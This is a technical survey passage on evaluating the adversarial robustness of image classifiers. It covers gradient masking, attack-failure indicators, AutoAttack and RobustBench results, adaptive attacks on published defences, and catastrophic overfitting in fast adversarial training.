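The noise seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy under PGD, but with EOT the noisy network is more than six points worse than the plain one. PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM throughout, so comparing the two would not have exposed the problem.

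The warning signs also miss networks that resist only one-step attacks, because they detect failures of iterated attacks, and those attacks succeed here. Gomes measured 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on one such network, which was trained with FGSM. As expected, PGD did better than FGSM on that network. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, and FGSM broke more images at a larger budget.

Carlini and colleagues call their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass it and some of the strongest defences had not met every item. They also advise comparing attacks image by image, since PGD can do better than FGSM on average and still fail on images where FGSM succeeds.

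### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned much of this advice into automatic checks. They describe six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail, each with an indicator and a repair:

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | its length is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
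| The gradient is unstable | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| The attack discards a success | the final image is classified correctly but an earlier one was not | return the best image found |
| The attack stops too early | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a different step size |
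| The attack ignores part of the defence | its examples fool a substitute network but not the real one | attack the whole defence |
| The attack gets stuck | it fails even without a budget | change the loss |

The PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python attack libraries could discard successful attacks because they returned the last image even if an earlier one had been misclassified.

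Stopping an attack too early can make a network look robust even if the network has no unusual component. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an excessive penalty on large weights. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalised network kept less than 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise.

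Pintor and colleagues applied the checks mainly to defences that others had already broken. Repairing the attacks reduced robust accuracy from 32% to 0% for random input transformations and from 75% to 3% for a classifier that rejects suspicious images. The robust accuracy of an ensemble that its designers had tested with only ten PGD steps fell from 48% to 0% when the attack took 100 steps. No check was triggered for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

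They also examined six published networks with high robust accuracy. On each network, attacks without a budget failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong. One of the six was trained with additional unlabelled images, and Gomes's PGD attack, also without a budget, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The failures on that network may therefore reflect how the attack was run. Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator is triggered.

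### Testing the attack on a network with known weaknesses

Another way to check an attack is to run it where adversarial examples certainly exist. The binarisation test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) keeps the defended network but replaces its final layer. For each test image, it fits a new two-class layer that gives some point within the budget a different label from the image. An attack that finds no such point must be too weak. The test also runs a random search for comparison, because an attack's success is little evidence of its strength if random search succeeds too.

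In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used this test on a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The attack in the original evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time. Plots of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, which became smaller when they averaged over the defence's randomness.

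They then built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the defence had kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a 500-step PGD attack lowered this to 54.0%. Generating the adversarial examples on a version of the network that simply averaged the layers' predictions lowered it to 32.6%, and EOT lowered it to 27.5%. With more steps, more random draws and a logit-based loss, accuracy fell to 11.3%. The network's gradients were misleading even though its perturbations resembled the target class, which the designers had taken as a good sign.

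Zhang and colleagues had also made a mistake in an earlier version of the report, because a bug in their code allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. One of the defence's designers found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images and checked them with a separate program.

### Measuring gradient masking

Gomes treated gradient masking as a matter of degree and tested several ways to measure it on CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two that worked best is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack find for the same image, which takes about 22 queries to compute. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations of consecutive PGD steps. Low values mean the initial gradient is a poor guide. The table shows both measures at 8/255, alongside accuracy in per cent.

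| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| FGSM training, failed run | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The similarity measure was useful for Feature Scatter. FGSM and PGD gave accuracies only four points apart, but their perturbations were less alike than for most of the other published defences, and AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to 39.0%. But the measure cannot distinguish gradient masking from ordinary fragility, because the undefended network scored as low as the failed FGSM-trained one.

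Gomes judged the measures mainly by how well they predicted the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. A measure that compares FGSM and PGD perturbations should predict that gap fairly well almost by construction, so its agreement with the gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The measures' values also depend on the architecture, and Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same design.

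## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

A network can withstand hundreds of PGD steps and still have almost no robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 100 steps from each of five starting points on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had published earlier that year. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network kept 85.7% accuracy, compared with 93.5% on clean images. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to the logit difference, reduced accuracy to 0.5%.

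Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are improved versions of PGD, the third is the boundary attack FAB, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers.

### Two weaknesses of PGD

PGD's first weakness is its fixed step size, because the best value differs between networks. On a network by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left 17.0% accuracy with steps of ε/10 but only 4.4% with steps of 2ε. On one by Chan and colleagues, the smaller steps worked better, leaving 1.9% accuracy compared with 9.7%. Running the attack for longer does not make up for a poor choice of step size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. In runs of 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not reach a higher loss either.

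The second weakness is that the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the logits. This dependence had also defeated the early attacks on defensive distillation. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 78.94% under PGD with each of the three step sizes Croce and Hein used. Its logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently not relied on this form of PGD.

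### APGD

Croce and Hein's version of PGD, Auto-PGD or APGD, sets its own step size. Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step from x_t to a point z, and then combines it with the previous movement:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1})).

The last term is momentum, which keeps the search moving partly in its earlier direction. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its budget to the other. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

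- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the search explore the whole budget with large steps, and the shorter later ones let it refine the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with it.

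The curved margin from the first section, m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ² with a budget of 1, shows how these rules work. The first step goes from 0 to 1, where the margin is 1 again. The slope there reverses the direction of the next step, so PGD with a fixed step of 2 would alternate between 1 and −1 forever. APGD instead moves to 1 − 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25 and then to 0.375, where the margin is −0.41. Halving alone, without momentum, would also reach a negative margin, but more slowly. The step would shrink to 1 at the first checkpoint and to 0.5 at the second, and the next move from 0 would reach δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.5.

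Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD left lower accuracy than all six on 32 networks. On average it left 54.00% accuracy, slightly below the 54.84% left by the PGD version that was most often the best. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to the logit difference lowered the average much further, to 49.46%. On most of the networks where PGD beat APGD, PGD did best with the largest step, 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that gradients on these networks are misleading, so PGD with such large steps succeeds as a kind of random search.

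### The difference-of-logits ratio

The logit difference avoids the rounding problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits. Let f₍₁₎ ≥ f₍₂₎ ≥ f₍₃₎ be the three largest logits. The difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, is

DLR(x, y) = −(f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)) / (f₍₁₎(x) − f₍₃₎(x)).

It lies between −1 and 0 while the classification is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither. The table checks this for three classes with logits of 5, 3 and −3, where the first class is the true one:

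| Loss | Logits 5, 3, −3 | Multiplied by 100 | Increased by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 32-bit | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Logit difference, rival minus true | −2 | −200 | −2 |
| DLR | −2/8 = −0.25 | −200/800 = −0.25 | −0.25 |

The denominator also affects the direction of the search, because the loss is highest when the second class is close to the first and the third is far behind.

With DLR, APGD left an average accuracy of 48.53%, about one point lower than with the logit difference. DLR's main advantage is that it trails by less on the networks where it is the weaker loss. Across the networks, the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

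AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The numerator becomes the true class's logit minus the target's, and the average of the third and fourth highest logits replaces the third in the denominator. Without that replacement, a target in third place would give a loss of exactly −1 whatever the logits were, so the gradient would be zero.

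Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, explain why it helps to target specific classes. Without a target, the first gradient may lead towards one wrong class when only another can be reached within the perturbation budget, and the search then ends at a point the model still classifies correctly. Their own attack tries to find a good initial direction without targeting each class in turn. It adds a term to the margin loss that rewards any change in the class probabilities, and gradually reduces that term's weight to zero.

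In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of APGD with DLR beat the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases. On a network by Zhang and Xu, the targeted form reduced accuracy to 37.54%, and the untargeted form reduced it to 49.40%. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one five times.

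### FAB and Square

FAB is a minimum-norm attack. It chooses each step using a linear approximation of the decision boundary, with a bias towards the clean image to keep the perturbation small. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if FAB's perturbation is no larger than ε. The original version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is too much computation for a dataset with 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that considers one rival class at a time, again with nine targets. FAB differentiates logits rather than probabilities, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

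Square uses only the network's output scores. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change only if the loss improves. On an ordinary network it needs many more trials than a gradient attack, but misleading gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack runs Square once with 5,000 queries and the other three attacks for 100 iterations per target.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives, in per cent, the robust accuracy the designers reported and the accuracy remaining after each attack. All the networks were tested on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of about 8/255, except the last, which was tested on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3.

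| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
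| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, MNIST | 97.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |

The first network was adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images, and the three gradient attacks nearly agree on it. On each of the others, at least one attack misses most of the adversarial perturbations that another finds. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found none and Square did best. Square was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. APGD with DLR was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. The attacks also succeed on different images, which is why AutoAttack's robust accuracy for Wang and Zhang's network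 is two points below that of any single attack.

### The results for published defences

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The largest drop, from 64.25% to 0%, was on an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. Some designers had used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may be due to sampling.

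In the one exception, Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had used a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

AutoAttack changed the ranking of the defences. Zhang and Xu had reported the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 68.7%, but their network scored 36.45% under AutoAttack, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Mądry and colleagues' results held up well, since both this figure and the 88.50% for their MNIST network are within two points of the lowest accuracies they had found in 2017.

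Croce and Hein also tested six networks with random components, three of them at two budgets. They averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step, as in EOT, and left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random change can make the network classify them correctly again. Accuracy was below the reported figure in all nine tests, by 6 to 38 points. Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on these networks because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur on the next random draw.

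According to Croce and Hein, most papers had relied on PGD or on weaker versions of it such as FGSM. They name the original attack only for Qin and colleagues, so it is unclear from their results how many of the claims rested on one-step tests. But too few steps was not always the problem. PGD with cross-entropy, steps of ε/4, 100 iterations and five restarts left 71.4% accuracy on Zhang and Xu's network and 69.1% on Wang and Zhang's. Both figures were higher than the designers had reported, so an evaluator who checked the claims with a longer run of this attack would have accepted them.

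### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network, whereas the adaptive attack that Athalye and colleagues had recommended is built for one finished defence, using full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with some form of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented all of them without new techniques. They thought the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

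One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient measures the slope of the current plateau but not the jumps. Xiao and colleagues had tested the defence with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.

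They then estimated the general slope around the image at each step from 20,000 random perturbations, with a standard deviation of 8/255 so that the samples covered many plateaus. After 100 steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack needs at least two million passes through the network per image, several hundred times as many as AutoAttack's Square run. The defence also made adversarial training worse, since PGD training alone keeps more than 40% accuracy at this perturbation budget.

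Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to the input and rejects the input if the logits change in an unusual way. Standard attacks tend to produce examples that look suspicious under this test, because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise restores the original label.

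Tramèr and colleagues looked for examples that resemble ordinary images in both respects. They took the logits of a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖₂².

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught 10%, which fell to 0% when the new objective was averaged over the noise. The designers had also averaged over the noise, using EOT, but this was not enough with the usual PGD loss. A stronger optimiser would not have helped them, because raising that loss makes an example easier to detect.

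A third case involved a classifier built from three networks, with random sampling and a separate detector. Its scores varied so much that it mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. This variation explained why random perturbations with a few thousand restarts brought its MNIST accuracy below 50%, which at first looked like a lack of robustness to noise.

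Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The detector is good evidence for this, since AutoAttack searches only for inputs that the network misclassifies and has no means of evading the detector's check as well. But Croce and Hein had already tested networks from four of the same thirteen papers, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of every network without any adaptation. A fixed set of attacks can therefore expose many false claims, though Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

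### RobustBench

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts the defences it accepts. A network must in general have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude many of the designs that had hindered gradient attacks. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and it ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

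On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large residual network from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The highest robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's 2020 study, at the same budget, was 59.53%.

The network in second place shows why the adaptive results matter. It is the leading network with MeanSparse added, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first. APGD combined with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly less than the leading network has without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, where a MeanSparse network scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack,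 compared with 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse.

Only five of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries have a lowest known accuracy more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's result. The largest gap is for k-winners-take-all, where 30 restarts of Square lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. These results suggest that AutoAttack is accurate for most networks that meet the rules, but they are not conclusive, because an entry shows no gap if nobody has attacked it in any other way. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not measure how far its result is from the worst case.

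For ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in the table that Croce and colleagues provided on 22 May 2026 was 59.68% at 4/255. The network, a type of vision transformer called Swin-L, classified 78.62% of clean images correctly. Other networks may have reached a higher accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% in the ℓ∞ norm for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, but this network is not in the table.

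## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

One-step training takes far less computation than PGD training, but by 2017 it had a poor reputation because the resulting networks failed against iterated attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by adding a random start. After minutes of training, their networks came close to the robustness of PGD-trained networks. They also found that small changes to the procedure could destroy this robustness very quickly, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

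### A random start for FGSM

Wong and colleagues took the idea from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that trains on the same batch several times and uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Each perturbation in that method starts from the previous one, and they suspected that any start away from the clean image would do. Their own procedure has four steps for each batch:

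1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Add α·sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)) to δ.
3. Clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

This takes two forward and backward passes per batch, while training against seven PGD steps takes eight. Tramèr and colleagues' random step of 2017 was similar, but it could change each pixel value only by −ε, 0 or ε. Over ten MNIST runs, their version averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, and the new version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

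The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For every row except the last, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once, then tested it with 50 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. The last row shows Mądry and colleagues' wider network, which they tested with a weaker attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy, % | PGD accuracy, % | Minutes |
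|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| "Free" training | 78.38 | 46.18 | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |
| PGD, 7 steps, Mądry and colleagues | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,966 |

Most of the difference between 4,966 minutes and 12 minutes comes from the smaller network and general speed-ups, which also make PGD training faster. With those in place, using the one-step attack instead of PGD cut training time by a factor of 5.7 and lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. On ImageNet at 2/255, the method reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, compared with 43.28% after 52 hours for free training.

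Since a PGD attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact value for two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, so one-step training can produce real robustness. Each was within a point of the network's accuracy under PGD attack.

Robustness depended critically on the step size α. A long enough step carries a pixel value from its random start to the edge of its budget. This happens to half of the values at α = 8/255, 62.5% at 10/255 and all of them at 16/255, where the robustness disappeared.

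### Collapse within an epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse in a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. It happened around epoch 23 of 30:

| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy, % | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| PGD accuracy, % | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient alignment (defined below) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

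Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was a good substitute for the stronger attack. In the collapse, the network loses its robustness on training images as well as test images, so it has overfitted to the attack rather than to the data. Long PGD training causes a different problem, in which robustness declines slowly and only on test images.

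Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated such a run and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images with small margins failed first. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did.

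### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by the gradient alignment,

E[cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))],

where cos is the cosine similarity and E is the average over images and over random perturbations η with entries between −ε and ε. The alignment was already 0.85 in a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at first.

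They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

On their account, the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The root-mean-square ℓ2 length after a random start and a step of size α is

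√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the perturbation has an expected length of about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for a plain FGSM step. For ε = 8/255, a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 should shorten the perturbation by the same amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this, stopping each training run before any collapse. Against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, accuracy was 45.35% after training with the shorter step, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full FGSM step.

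Wong and colleagues had instead credited the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against PGD but setting every pixel change to exactly −ε or ε. The network reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so intermediate pixel changes are not necessary if the attack finds a good direction.

The random start does not eliminate the risk of collapse either. In their experiments, it raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was 0%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the method also collapses if training continues for many epochs. It attributes the success of shorter runs to the network recovering its robustness after a collapse rather than avoiding one.

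### Errors that a full step jumps over

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to training only on perturbations of the maximum size. This produces the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, in which the network misclassifies points between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step, as in the curved example of the first section. Wong and colleagues had seen signs of this. On a collapsed network, PGD tended to change pixels by much less than the budget ε, whereas on a robust network it changed most of them by nearly the full ε.

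In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM at many budgets on a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. It may explain the 2016 finding by Kurakin and colleagues that a network trained at one fixed ε was robust only at that ε. An evaluator can detect this overfitting by running FGSM at several budgets.

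The two accounts describe the same collapsed state. A loss that rises and then falls along the FGSM direction cannot have a constant gradient, so errors inside the budget and low gradient alignment occur together. The accounts disagree about what causes the collapse. Training on PGD perturbations pushed out to the edge of the budget did not cause one, so full length alone is not enough. Full length seems harmful mainly when the direction comes from a single gradient.

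Neither account fits every result. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network trained with a random start collapsed to 0.1% accuracy, while their network trained with plain FGSM kept 20.6%. A random start shortens the perturbations, so the first network should have done better if shorter perturbations were always safer. They did not repeat the run with other random seeds, so the collapse may have been due to chance.

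Other researchers have looked for the trigger in the data or the gradients:

- *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that those with large gradients collapsed first as the step size grew.
- *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the collapse to tiny, fragile gradient entries, which still change their pixels by the full FGSM step.
- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They report that the perturbations contain patterns that distinguish the classes, which recalls the label leaking of 2016.
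- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

The loss of shared features could just as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause, since the comparison only covers networks before and after it. The subset experiment is better evidence of a cause because it tested the effect of changing the training data.

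### Gradient alignment as a remedy

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. The table gives the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each network was trained without early stopping and tested at the same budget used in training.

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
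|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04 | 33.24 |

At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 44.54% and the random-start network's to 42.80%, so GradAlign's advantage was not an artefact of testing with PGD. At 16/255, AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 20.56%.

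The GradAlign penalty makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training, because each update has to differentiate a gradient. Training against two PGD steps needs only about one and a half times as many passes as FGSM training and was slightly more robust at 8/255. GradAlign is worth the extra computation mainly at large budgets, where two-step training collapses as well. Two-step training averaged 9.92% at 16/255 with a standard deviation of 14 points, so evidently some runs collapsed and others did not.

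### Noise and regularisers

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided the slow penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, draws the random start from a wider range than the budget and does not clip the result. They report that it matches or beats GradAlign and trains three times as fast. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and improved the results, and adding noise to the image was enough even without any alignment.

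Most regularisers penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. NuAT, for example, puts these differences for a whole batch in a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. LIET, from 2025, instead removes label information from training.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods, using the same small residual networks, 100 epochs and no extra data. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy (%) at 8/255 for some of these methods, with training times for CIFAR-10. The last row is Pan's later method, which follows the same protocol.

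| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
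| Pan | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

Plain FGSM scores 37.28% here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step PGD attack, and that checkpoint can come from before a collapse. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Because the fast methods average their weights, it is fairer to compare them with PGD training that does the same. In that comparison, LIET scores slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, matches PGD training on TinyImageNet, and takes about 40% of the time.

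NuAT's results show how much a regulariser can depend on tuning. NuAT was the best of the benchmark's fast methods on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on the two harder datasets. Pan traced a similar failure in a related method to the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty. After Pan reduced that penalty and strengthened another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovered from 11.20% to about 27%.

### Steps that adapt to the curvature

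Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adjusts the step size during training. Let g be the loss gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic, it is highest along this direction at

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

For the curved margin in the first section, a full step of 1 exactly reverses the slope, so pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ = −1. The formula then gives α* = 0.5, where the margin is lowest.

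SORA needs almost no additional computation. The backward pass that updates the weights also yields g′, and SORA uses a running average of the fraction from earlier batches to set the next step. It fixes the numerator at 0.02, caps α* at 2ε and draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

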